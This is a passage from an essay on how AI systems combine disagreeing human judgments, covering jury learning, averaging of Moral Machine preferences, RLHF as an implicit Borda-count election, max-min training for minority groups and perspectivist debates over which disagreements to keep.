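*w* = ((1/*n*) Σ *j*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The setting α controls how much the formula penalises inequality between jurors. Suppose three jurors give one response scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all give another response 0.5. With α at 0, the formula is the ordinary average, and the first response wins 0.63 to 0.5. With α at 1, it is the geometric mean, and the first response loses 0.43 to 0.5. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, and the first response loses 0.1 to 0.5. The deployer's choice of α can therefore reverse the verdict of the same jurors. The roadmap also warns that estimating each juror's scores may take a lot of data and that one person's 0.9 may not mean the same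 as another's. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to train a system on such a jury by giving the system a separate objective for each person affected.

The juries that platforms run consist of people. The Chinese social media companies Douyin and Sina Weibo ask users to act as "digital jurors" in content moderation. Yu (2025) interviewed 15 of these jurors and found that a sense of civic duty motivates them, though the work can also turn into entertainment or a small unpaid task. Like the predicted jurors, the human jurors don't deliberate.

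Meta has cut human moderators and begun testing more advanced AI systems. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that staff complain these systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replies that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules.

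## Whether a jury escapes majority rule

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning as an answer to majority vote, but they don't promise to do away with majorities. They want to give deployers "explicit control of how majorities are formed". A critic can turn that phrase into an argument against them:

1. A classifier has to give one answer for each item.
2. The answer comes from combining the jurors' judgments.
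3. The usual ways of combining judgments favour the larger bloc.
4. So a jury changes which majority rules, but a majority still rules.

The argument works for a jury that decides by majority vote. Suppose a platform gives eight of twelve seats to a group that makes up a fifth of its users. Whenever the jurors from that group agree, they win, whatever the other four fifths of users think. The platform may have good reasons for this, for instance if most of the abuse targets that group, but a majority of the jury still overrules the rest. The third premise can fail with other ways of combining judgments, and the first fails for some AI systems.

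### The same twelve jurors under two rules

The earlier jury had seven A jurors, who would each rate a comment 0.6, and five B jurors, who would each rate it 1.8. A comment counts as toxic above 1. This one stays up by seven to five if the jurors vote, but comes down if the system averages their ratings, because the average is 1.1. Group B needs seven seats to remove the comment by a vote, but only five to remove it by an average.

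Gordon and colleagues' system averages ratings but takes a vote on yes-or-no labels. The number of seats a minority needs to change the jury's verdict may therefore depend on whether the people collecting the data used a five-point scale or a yes-or-no question, a choice they perhaps made just for convenience.

The average helps group B here because it takes into account how strongly jurors feel. The B jurors are 0.8 above the cut-off, and the A jurors are 0.4 below it. If the A jurors had rated the comment 0, meaning completely harmless, the same jury would have scored 0.75, and B would have needed seven seats, the same number as in a majority vote.

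An average is also more sensitive than a vote to prediction errors. Annotator models tend to pull dissenters' ratings towards everyone else's. If the model predicted 1.5 for the B jurors instead of 1.8, the jury's average would fall to 0.975 and the comment would stay up. The vote would still be seven to five, because 1.5 and 1.8 both count as an objection.

Annotators who knew their ratings would be averaged would have a reason to exaggerate. On a scale from 0 to 4, everyone who objected to a comment would rate it 4 and everyone else would rate it 0. Three objectors out of twelve would then produce a score of exactly 1, and four would produce 1.33. The average would then work as a vote count in which any four jurors could remove a comment.

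### A bloc of four in twelve

Suppose four jurors always vote together and the other eight do too. Under majority vote, the four lose whenever the two groups disagree. Losing occasionally is normal in voting. If five people voted by independent coin tosses, each would be on the winning side about 69% of the time. But if two of the five always voted together against the other three, those two would never win.

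A deployer could instead remove a comment whenever four jurors object. The bloc could then get any comment removed, but it could not keep one up if the other eight jurors objected. A minority whose slang sounds abusive to outsiders would need the opposite rule, under which four votes keep a comment up. The deployer has to decide whether it is worse to remove a comment wrongly or to leave one up wrongly. Any four jurors can use the veto, including four whom nobody meant to protect.

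If one randomly drawn juror decides each case, the four win a third of the disputes, matching their share of the seats. However, similar comments may get opposite verdicts.

A rule that protects the worst-off group requires an estimate of how much each side stands to lose. Suppose that, on some common scale, each of the eight would lose 3 points if a comment were removed, and each of the four would lose 5 points if it stayed up. The total loss is 24 points if the comment is removed and 20 if it stays up, so a rule that minimises the average loss keeps it. A rule that minimises the largest individual loss removes it. That rule would still remove the comment if only one juror stood to lose 5 points and the other eleven stood to lose 3. This protects small groups strongly but also gives a lot of power to one unusually sensitive person.

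| Rule | Disputes won by the bloc of four |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | None |
| Four objections remove a comment | All those in which the bloc wants removal, and no others |
| One randomly drawn juror decides | One in three, by luck |
| Avoid the largest individual loss | Those in which each of the four would lose more than each of the eight |

The third premise is therefore true of voting but not of every rule. The second premise is false when the system draws one juror at random, because it then doesn't combine anything. A deployer who reallocates jury seats but keeps the vote only changes who is outvoted.

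### Averaging people's moral preferences

A jury combines judgments about one item at a time. Developers can also combine people's general moral preferences once and use the result for every later case. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this for self-driving cars. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million such choices, an average of roughly 14 each.

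The researchers described every outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many pregnant women, athletes or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each visitor, they estimated 23 weights that made that visitor's choices as probable as possible. They scored an outcome for a visitor by multiplying each number by the visitor's weight for it and adding the results. They then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million visitors. The car would choose the outcome that scores highest with the average weights.

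Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters at the last step. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, accepts the outcome with the highest average score. But by that point averaging has already settled the disagreement between visitors by reducing their preferences to one set, so the proof is not a reason to ignore the choice of rule.

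They also tested 3,000 dilemmas to see whether the average weights produced the same outcome as an election among the individual models. The results matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The election used Borda count, which is the same as majority vote when there are only two options. The 98.2% therefore measures how often the system reproduces the majority's choice, and is little help in estimating how often a minority would prevail.

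### How much a 30% minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what averaging does to a minority. In their model the population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. An arrow of length 1 represents each group's weights. If the minority's share of the population is α, the combined arrow points in the direction of

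(1 − α) × majority's arrow + α × minority's arrow

The options vary at random in every direction, so the chance that two arrows rank a pair of options differently is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The share of disputes that the minority wins is then

(angle between the combined arrow and the majority's) / (angle between the minority's arrow and the majority's)

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about sparing those who obey the traffic rules. With one axis for each concern, the two groups' arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart, and the average is (0.7, 0.3). When one option is better on lives and the other is better on obeying the rules, the minority wins only if its option's advantage is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as large as the majority's. The average arrow lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's,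 about 26% of the way to the minority's.

Suppose the arrows are 150 degrees apart, so the minority and majority want nearly opposite things. The minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15). The average lies 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5%, of disputes. Its share is small because the opposing parts of the two arrows partly cancel, and what remains of them points in the majority's direction. As the angle grows from 90 to 150 degrees, disputes rise from half of all cases to five in six, while the minority wins a smaller share of them. At 180 degrees it would win none.

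Both figures are below 30%, which is Feffer and colleagues' main complaint about averaging. But they are above zero, which is what the minority would get from a vote on each case. Averaging partly escapes majority rule, and it works best for minorities that don't disagree much with the majority.

The model also assumes that all arrows have the same length, but in Noothigattu and colleagues' system, people whose choices follow their weights very consistently get longer arrows and so count for more. If the minority's arrow in the 90-degree example were twice as long as the majority's, the minority would win about 45% of disputes. A very consistent minority could thus win a much larger share of disputes than its share of the population, even though nobody chose to give consistent people more influence.

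### When people misreport their preferences

Feffer and colleagues then let both groups lie about their preferences. A 30% minority can move the combined arrow at most 25.4 degrees away from whatever the majority reports. The majority can always find a report that brings the combined arrow back to its own true preferences.

In the 90-degree example, the minority can't do better than report its true arrow, (0, 1). The majority can respond by reporting (0.90, −0.43), in effect pretending that it would rather hit people who obey the rules. The weighted sum is then (0.63, 0), which points exactly where the majority wanted, and the minority wins no disputes. The same is true of every stable outcome in the model, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report. When the arrows are 154.6 degrees apart or more, no stable outcome exists.

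To answer strategically, people need to know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that they wouldn't need to conspire. Visitors to a website about imaginary car crashes probably didn't answer strategically, but a carmaker that announced it would follow the results might get less honest answers.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the median is always the majority's value, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives the minority its full 30%. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, and a carmaker would probably struggle to defend it after an accident.

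Researchers have run into the same difficulty with chatbots. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes recent work by Kleine Buening and colleagues on raters who manipulate their comparisons. The researchers' remedy, Median-of-MLEs, limits what a rater can gain by manipulation. Feffer and colleagues' result gives some reason to check how minorities fare under this method, since resistance to manipulation and a fair share for minorities are separate goals.

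### Preference training as an election

Ordinary preference training also combines the views of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that this amounts to choosing a voting rule, though developers rarely think of it that way. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a scoring model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda score here is the average chance that a random rater prefers it to another response.

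Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If *r* is the learned score and P(*y* over *z*) is the share of raters who prefer response *y* to response *z*, the training loss is lowest when, for every response *y*,

average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of P(*y* over *z*)

where σ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability. The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side goes up whenever *r*(*y*) goes up, so the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher learned score.

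Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke about priests, and it could tell a sharp joke, tell a mild joke or refuse. 55% of the raters rank the sharp joke first, the mild joke second and the refusal last. The other 45% rank the mild joke first, the refusal second and the sharp joke last.

| Response | Preferred to the other two by | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp joke | 55% and 55% | 0.55 | 2 |
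| Mild joke | 45% and 100% | 0.725 | 1 |
| Refusal | 45% and 0% | 0.225 | 0 |

Ordinary training on all the raters' choices favours the mild joke, even though a majority prefers the sharp one. But many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a rule known as Copeland's, which puts the sharp joke first. Keeping the disagreement therefore changes the result here, though it can't when a classifier chooses between only two answers with a cut-off at 0.5.

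A weakness of Borda count is that its result depends on which responses are included. If the developer leaves out the refusal, the sharp joke wins by 55 to 45. Adding several near-copies of one response can also change the ranking, and language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer still has to define what counts as close. Whoever generates the candidate responses therefore has some influence over the result, as a deployer does when allocating the seats on a jury.

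Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 55% falsely ranked the mild joke last, its Borda score would drop to 0.45 and the sharp joke would win.

With only two responses, Borda count is the same as majority vote, and its result can go against a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point from the interruption, while each of the others gains 10 points from learning about the grant. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but it loses four in five comparisons.

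A developer can't recover these strengths of feeling from one anonymous comparison per person. The result is 50–50 both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when two halves of the population have strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart. The developer then has to record which answers came from the same person, as they would for an annotator model.

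### How much average satisfaction training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly preference training can serve users on average. They defined distortion as the highest average satisfaction any model could reach, divided by the average satisfaction the trained model achieves. A distortion of 5 means that average satisfaction is a fifth of what it could have been. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the response they like better. At β = 10, someone who likes one response 0.2 more than another picks it 88% of the time.

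If each person supplies one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population, or about 5 when β = 10. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer alternative to RLHF, matches this limit. For large β, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as large, and it can be far larger when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do.

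These are worst cases, and the usual loss may be much smaller. Haghtalab also co-authored a 2026 conference paper whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" (listed in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026).

A method can also give the average user a good guarantee while following strict majority rule. Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. The sharp joke beats both of its rivals, so in its pure form the method would choose it every time. It mixes responses only when the majorities form a cycle, where the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. In this example, RLHF's older rule serves the 45% better.

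### Training for the group that fares worst

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule that protects the worst-off group to language models. It fits a separate scoring model for each group of raters, alternating between estimating which group each rater belongs to and refitting the groups' scoring models. Dawid and Skene similarly alternated between estimating patients' true answers and observers' error rates. *MaxMin-RLHF* then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst.

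To show why this might be necessary, the researchers used film reviews and two artificial groups. The majority wanted positive texts and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short texts and didn't care about tone. A language model trained on a single score wrote very positive texts but did not keep them short. The researchers also proved that the minimum a group loses from a single score is higher for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences.

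The film reviews were an easy case, because a text can be both short and positive. On a contested item, there may be no response that satisfies everyone. Suppose response A is worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.2 to the minority, while response B is worth 0.4 and 0.5. If the minority is a fifth of the population, the averages are 0.76 for A and 0.42 for B. The max-min rule picks B, because B's lowest score is 0.4 and A's is 0.2. Compared with A, each member of the majority loses 0.5 and each member of the minority gains 0.3. The rule would make the same choice if the minority were one person in a thousand.

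The comparison between groups is also poorly grounded, because preference training uses only differences between scores. Adding 0.3 to all of the minority's scores would fit the raters' choices equally well. The minority's scores would then be 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and the rule would pick A. A developer therefore has to decide how many groups there are, and what counts as zero satisfaction for each, before identifying the worst-off group.

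Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is related but doesn't need named groups. It estimates a range of possible scores for each response and uses the bottom of that range. They tested it on a mixture of two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary scoring model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The cautious rule reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Because the hidden disagreement in this test was between two sets of instructions, the result doesn't show whether the same caution would protect a minority of raters or just make a chatbot avoid anything that somebody might dislike.

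### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majority voting has another problem, which arises even when no group loses more often than another. Three jurors judging the man who secretly read his partner's messages might all accept the principle that he did wrong if he invaded her privacy and had no good excuse.

| | Did he invade her privacy? | Did he lack a good excuse? | Did he do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
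| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Juror 2 thinks his suspicions excused him, and juror 3 thinks couples have no secrets on their phones. Each juror is consistent, but majority votes on each question produce the inconsistent result that he invaded her privacy, had no excuse, and did nothing wrong. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

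If all four combinations of answers to the first two questions are equally common, about 9% of three-person juries will contradict themselves in this way. The share rises as jurors are added, approaching 25% for very large juries with an odd number of members. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that, on linked questions like these, no fixed rule can accept every consistent set of individual views, count everyone equally, treat every question the same way and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

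The problem appears when a platform wants reasons as well as a verdict, for instance when one jury decides whether a comment is an insult, whether it is serious and whether it should come down. A deployer who asks only about removal won't notice it. The same three jurors find that the man did wrong if the deployer derives the verdict from their votes on the reasons, but that he didn't if they vote on the verdict alone. The order of questions is therefore another choice that can matter as much as how the jury seats are allocated.

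Noothigattu and colleagues' average weights avoid contradictory rankings because every choice comes from a single set of numbers, but that set may not match anyone's actual moral outlook. Having one randomly drawn juror answer all three questions is also consistent, and the answers reflect an actual person's outlook.

### Giving more than one answer

The first premise, that the system must give one answer, is true of a car that has to swerve or stay on course but often false of a chatbot. If someone asks whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages, the chatbot can set out both views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect several views, and each deals with the majority differently.

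An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable at a given time. On the story about the messages, such a model would explain why some people condemn the man and others excuse him. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the suggestion that ordinary chatbots already do this to some extent, because long answers tend to include several perspectives. One system produces such answers by consulting several models, each built for a particular community, and using another model to summarise their responses. The later *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do this by itself.

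Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. The roadmap suggests polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 20%, the model would include the view of the 40% who excuse the man, but not a view held by 15%. This threshold is much lower than a majority, but whether a view is included still depends on how many people hold it. Without any minimum, the model would have to present every view that anyone holds, including cruel or plainly mistaken ones.

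A steerable model answers from the perspective the user or deployer requests, such as that of a particular religion or school of ethics, so no majority needs to agree on the answer. The deployer must still choose which perspectives to offer, and the roadmap warns that broad labels can reduce a group to a stereotype. The same problem affected the demographic prompts that Occhipinti and colleagues tested.

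A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of people condemn the man, so does the model in 60% of its replies. This amounts to drawing a juror at random each time. Minority views get their exact share of the replies, but each user sees only one reply. Preference training seems to make models match the population less closely. The roadmap compares several language models before and after such training or similar fine-tuning, using opinion surveys from three countries and a personality test. The trained versions were further from people's answers in every comparison except GPT-3's on the personality test, and the researchers were unsure which versions of GPT-3 they were comparing. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match.

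Giving several answers helps most when the user only wants advice. A moderation system has to act, but it can treat readers differently. A social network could predict how each reader would rate a comment and hide it only from those who would find it toxic. No majority would then decide what anyone sees. But if the comment spreads a rumour about a woman, hiding it from her doesn't stop her neighbours from reading it.

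## Which disagreements deserve to be kept

The woman in the rumour example has a better claim than her neighbours to decide about the comment, because she probably knows whether the rumour is true and she is the one it will hurt. Even if she had no special knowledge and nothing to lose, there might be a reason to keep her judgment next to theirs, because there may be no single right answer about when gossip is wrong.

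Researchers who keep annotators' disagreement often don't say which of these reasons they have in mind. Xu and Jurgens, who reviewed more than 110 works, describe the field's assessment of fairness as descriptive rather than normative. Researchers can measure whose labels a model predicts badly without arguing how the model ought to treat those people. The reason matters because each one favours different people and a different method.

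The argument from knowledge is that dissenters may have noticed something the others missed. It supports asking annotators who are well informed about the item why they disagree, and giving their judgments more weight, however few they are. It assumes that some answers are better than others, and it gives no reason to keep a disagreement once everyone has learned what the dissenters knew.

The argument from stakes is that people are owed a say in decisions that affect them, even if they know no more than anyone else. This fits reserving jury seats for those people or giving them a veto. Jury learning is the obvious tool, though it is debatable whether people have had a say if a model predicted their votes.

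The argument from pluralism is that a contested moral question may have several acceptable answers, or no true one. It supports including everyone who holds a view, and it fits soft labels and chatbots that present more than one side. Only this argument supports keeping a disagreement permanently, but it offers no way to choose a verdict when someone has to act. It also doesn't imply that all views should count equally, because that is a separate moral principle that needs its own defence.

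### A lone expert

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, show how a majority vote can discard the most useful judgment in the set. They use a case like this one: five people check an AI system's answers for privacy problems, and one realises that a harmless-looking answer would identify somebody if an attacker combined it with other datasets. The other four have never heard of such attacks and mark the answer safe.

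Suppose one in ten answers of this kind is unsafe, and the expert flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Her flag multiplies the odds that the answer is unsafe by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. The other four annotators would have said "safe" either way, so their votes add no evidence. The answer is probably unsafe, even though four of the five annotators passed it.

A soft label would reduce her flag to a share of 0.2. Partial pooling and Dawid and Skene's method would probably discount it too, since nothing in the labels shows that she knows something the other annotators don't. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend collecting justifications as well as labels, so that others can check the justifications and give less weight to judgments based on poor evidence.

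The other two arguments don't support her. The people with a stake are those the answer would identify, and whether it would identify them is a factual question.

Fazelpour and Fleisher call the general problem perspectival homogenization, which occurs when some part of an AI system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. They argue that it also does harm in tasks usually called objective, such as labelling clinical data or testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. They think disagreement is most valuable when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge that only some people have, and that it may add little to routine work. Even unexplained disagreement is a useful warning, because a developer who learns that annotators disagreed about certain posts should trust a classifier less on similar posts.

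They also claim, more strongly, that the benefits come from people exchanging reasons and not from combining judgments made in isolation. If that is right, soft labels, annotator models and predicted juries all miss most of the benefit, because annotators work alone and predicted jurors never talk. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since averages of independent guesses can be very accurate. Basile and colleagues also point out that collecting labels separately includes the views of people who would be intimidated in a group debate. The claim does hold for the privacy case, where the four colleagues would probably change their answers after a short explanation.

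### A slur that most annotators don't know

Suppose a post contains a word that most annotators take for a harmless nickname but members of a small ethnic group recognise as a slur. The argument from knowledge implies that one informed objection should outweigh any number of approvals from annotators who don't know the word is a slur. The argument from stakes implies that the group's objections deserve extra weight even if every annotator knows, because the group's members are the target. Pluralism requires only a record that some people objected, which helps the group little if its members are 2% of the annotators.

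Often there is no objection to record because nobody in the group sees the post. If the group makes up 2% of the pool and five randomly drawn annotators see each post, about 90% of posts reach no member of the group. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, list this among the reasons why recruiting a diverse pool isn't enough. They suggest assigning items to annotators with relevant expertise, including lived experience.

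Fleisig and colleagues also explain why a developer might discard the objection when it does appear. "Bias" can mean prejudice, or the distance between someone's answers and the true value. A developer who takes the average label as the truth will find that the person who recognised the slur is biased in the statistical sense, and may then assume that she is prejudiced or careless. They point out that the average may instead reflect prejudice.

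Fazelpour and Fleisher think that reserving seats for the group often fails to give the jury the insight it needs. They draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that people gain special insight into an oppressive practice by reflecting on it together and resisting it. Members of the group are more likely than others to have done this, but membership alone doesn't provide the insight, and outsiders can acquire it. A deployer who fills a seat with any member of the group might choose someone who has never heard the slur, and then feel falsely confident that the jury is inclusive. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups instead.

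That is good advice for a deployer who wants insight, but one who wants to give affected people a say might fill the same jury seat differently. A group member who has never heard the word has as strong a claim to the seat as an activist, because the abuse targets both of them, and an advocacy group's leaders may not share its members' views.

Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling. Medical images belong near the expert end and a community's own norms near the democratic end. Fleisig and colleagues want developers to choose a point openly instead of defaulting to majority vote. Choosing openly would be an improvement, but a single spectrum has no obvious place for people who are badly affected and poorly informed, whom the argument from stakes is meant to protect.

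Recruiting from the group would also mean that the people who know most about the slur have to read the most abuse about themselves. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this may be an undue burden, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve those annotators any better.

### A prejudiced majority

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. Suppose that 70% of a region's annotators see nothing wrong with a landlord who refuses Roma tenants. Keeping the disagreement gives a soft label of 0.7 for "not wrong", and applying a cut-off of 0.5 to that label restores the majority's verdict.

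Pluralism is the weakest of the three arguments here. It keeps the views of the 30% who object, but it also gives those of the other 70% a permanent place, and a chatbot that presents every widely held view would present the landlord's as a respectable option. The argument from knowledge can support the objectors, but only by assuming that the majority is wrong. Part of that assumption is easy to defend, because prejudice usually involves false beliefs about people, which anyone who knows those people can correct.

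Under the argument from stakes, Roma people get seats on the jury because they could lose a home. The landlord will reply that the decision affects him too. Most of us would say that having a home matters more than a landlord's preference about his tenants, but that ranking doesn't come from the labels.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, accept that crowds pass on their shared prejudices. Their model, Delphi, learned from 1.7 million judgments, mainly by educated white Americans, to predict whether people would approve of an action. The researchers follow the philosopher John Rawls, who came to think that general principles of justice and people's judgments about cases should correct each other. To look for prejudice, they gave Delphi 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as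 "poor people have the right to own property", and it rejected 1.3% of them.

The researchers cut this to 0.7% by adding training examples on questions that Delphi had answered badly in a public demonstration. They chose the questions, but crowd workers again supplied the answers. This can work when most people reject a prejudice once asked about it directly. If most people openly endorse the prejudice, it would only add more prejudiced labels. A fixed rule that nobody may lose housing because of their ethnicity would protect Roma tenants whether or not the developer had kept any disagreement.

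### A juror who endorses cruelty

A juror reads about a man who beats his dog for fun and answers "not wrong". The juror has read the story carefully and gives the same answer two weeks later, so a consistency check would not remove him.

Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not all minority positions merit preservation, and asking annotators for their reasons is one way to find out which do. A dissenting annotator who explains that the story describes a film scene with a fake dog has noticed something the others missed, but one who says that he enjoys that sort of thing has given no reason to think the others are mistaken.

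The dog has the most at stake but can't sit on a jury. The juror has some claim to be heard if the rule will also govern his own posts, but that doesn't entitle him to get the rule he wants.

He is the hardest case for pluralism. If no moral answer is better than any other, his is as good as anyone's, but most pluralists would say that a question can have several acceptable answers and many unacceptable ones. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They complain that researchers rarely state such limits for social and moral tasks, so nobody can dispute them. Pluralism doesn't determine where the limit lies, so the deployer has to bring in another principle, such as a concern for suffering, and thereby gains the power to exclude jurors.

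Some datasets may already exclude this juror without anyone deciding to. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checks to catch careless workers without punishing dissent, including control items on which no one could reasonably disagree. If the dog story is one of these items, the check removes the cruel juror along with the people who clicked at random, and the dataset's documentation will probably describe them all as low quality. A researcher studying how common such attitudes are would want his answer kept, and it can stay in the records without counting towards any verdict.

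### Guessing the weight of an ox

Talat and colleagues also aimed their main objection at the original 2021 version of Delphi. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean guess came very close to the truth. An ox has one weight, which anyone can check with a scale. They argue that morality has no such answer, so averaging moral judgments as if they were guesses of that kind is a category error.

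Averaging guesses of the ox's weight works because some are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel. Prejudiced judgments mostly err in the same direction, so adding annotators only measures the prejudice more precisely. This is a serious problem even for someone who believes in moral truth. Talat and colleagues go further and say there is nothing to measure. That is in slight tension with their Roma example, in which they call discrimination unethical whatever the majority thinks. The two positions are consistent if some moral views are wrong but no measurement could prove it. But then the problem with averaging is that crowds are unreliable judges and nobody can check their answers, which is a narrower objection than calling it a category error.

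The objection based on the ox comparison doesn't apply to a soft label that only records a 60–40 split, because recording the split doesn't imply that either side is right. Whether it applies to a jury's average rating depends on how the deployer uses the average. The deployer may treat it as a fair way to reach a decision, like an election, which adds up opinions without being meant to estimate a hidden quantity. The objection doesn't apply then, but the deployer needs the argument from stakes, or something like it, to explain why these jurors should decide. If the deployer presents the average as a more accurate moral judgment, the objection applies in full.

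Other parts of the critique do apply to methods that keep judgments separate. Talat and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could only reproduce what a poll of the same population would have found. Moral views change, as they did about slavery and homosexuality, and they change through argument. An annotator model keeps predicting the judgments a person would have made when she labelled the data, and she can't update it when she changes her mind. Talat and colleagues call a model built from existing judgments "populism without democracy", because it relies on what people think but gives them no way to take part. The same criticism applies to a predicted jury, which may be more misleading because it looks like participation. One advantage over Delphi is that outsiders can dispute the jury's composition if the deployer publishes it.

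In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a revised version of their earlier paper, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) also repeat their argument that a system trained on truly diverse annotators would contradict itself. A survey of moral opinion should contain conflicting judgments, but a system that tells people what is right can't follow all of them. This is a problem for Delphi, which gives a single answer. A system that attributes each judgment to a particular person doesn't contradict itself, just as a newspaper doesn't when it prints opposing letters. That defence fails when a platform removes a comment, because the platform is then enforcing one of the judgments.

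Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi only describes what its annotators think, and that they themselves don't necessarily endorse those views. Talat and colleagues had already rejected this defence because a system that judges new situations sets norms whatever its makers intend. They conclude that automating ethical decisions closes off debate and is incompatible with ethics as a social practice. That seems right for a machine whose verdicts are final, but it is too strong for a moderation system whose users can appeal to a person and whose operators revise the rules when an appeal succeeds.

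### Sincere labels and tired workers

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". An annotator who says a comment is harmless may mean it and still be wrong. He particularly criticizes Aroyo and Welty for presenting the spread of annotators' answers as a new theory of truth. In his view, they had only described opinion, and six of their seven "myths" concern method, not truth.

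This is a strong objection to keeping dissent for the sake of knowledge, because sincerity doesn't make a label accurate. It matters much less to the argument from stakes. A vote counts because it expresses what the voter wants, and the voter doesn't have to prove it right. Basile and colleagues can also partly answer the objection, since they never claim that all labels are equally true. They say that on complex items most annotators may be wrong and the real experts may be in the minority, and they list separating subjectivity from error as an unsolved problem.

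Valette also objects to annotators' working conditions. He compares annotation to a production line where project managers make the decisions and annotators do small, repetitive tasks alone and for little money, sometimes reading harmful material for hours. Keeping their labels separate does not change these conditions. He notes that the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online statement of the movement's aims, condemns the loss of annotators' opinions but mentions their low pay only in a footnote.

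Working conditions also affect what the labels mean. Valette points out that variation can come from arduous work, and asks whether anyone knows if the annotator was tired, hungry or worried. Workers who re-labelled offensive tweets reversed a quarter of their own answers within two weeks, which gives some support to this suspicion. A developer who keeps every label may therefore keep a good deal of variation caused by fatigue. The argument from stakes is also weaker, because the crowd workers behind jury learning's toxicity data had no part in deciding how their ratings would be used. It is a stretch to say that a model of those ratings gives them a say. Fleisig and colleagues would like participants to help define the problem and evaluate the results, but they admit that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly.

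Valette would replace much of this piecework with fewer and more thoughtful judgments. Instead of paying people to mark hateful tweets one by one, a researcher could collect everything written by someone known to post hate regularly, or use texts that already carry a label, such as reviews with star ratings. This would spare workers much unpleasant reading. However, somebody still has to decide who counts as a regular poster of hate, and if one expert decides alone, the dataset will contain no disagreement with that decision.

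### The same verdict for different reasons

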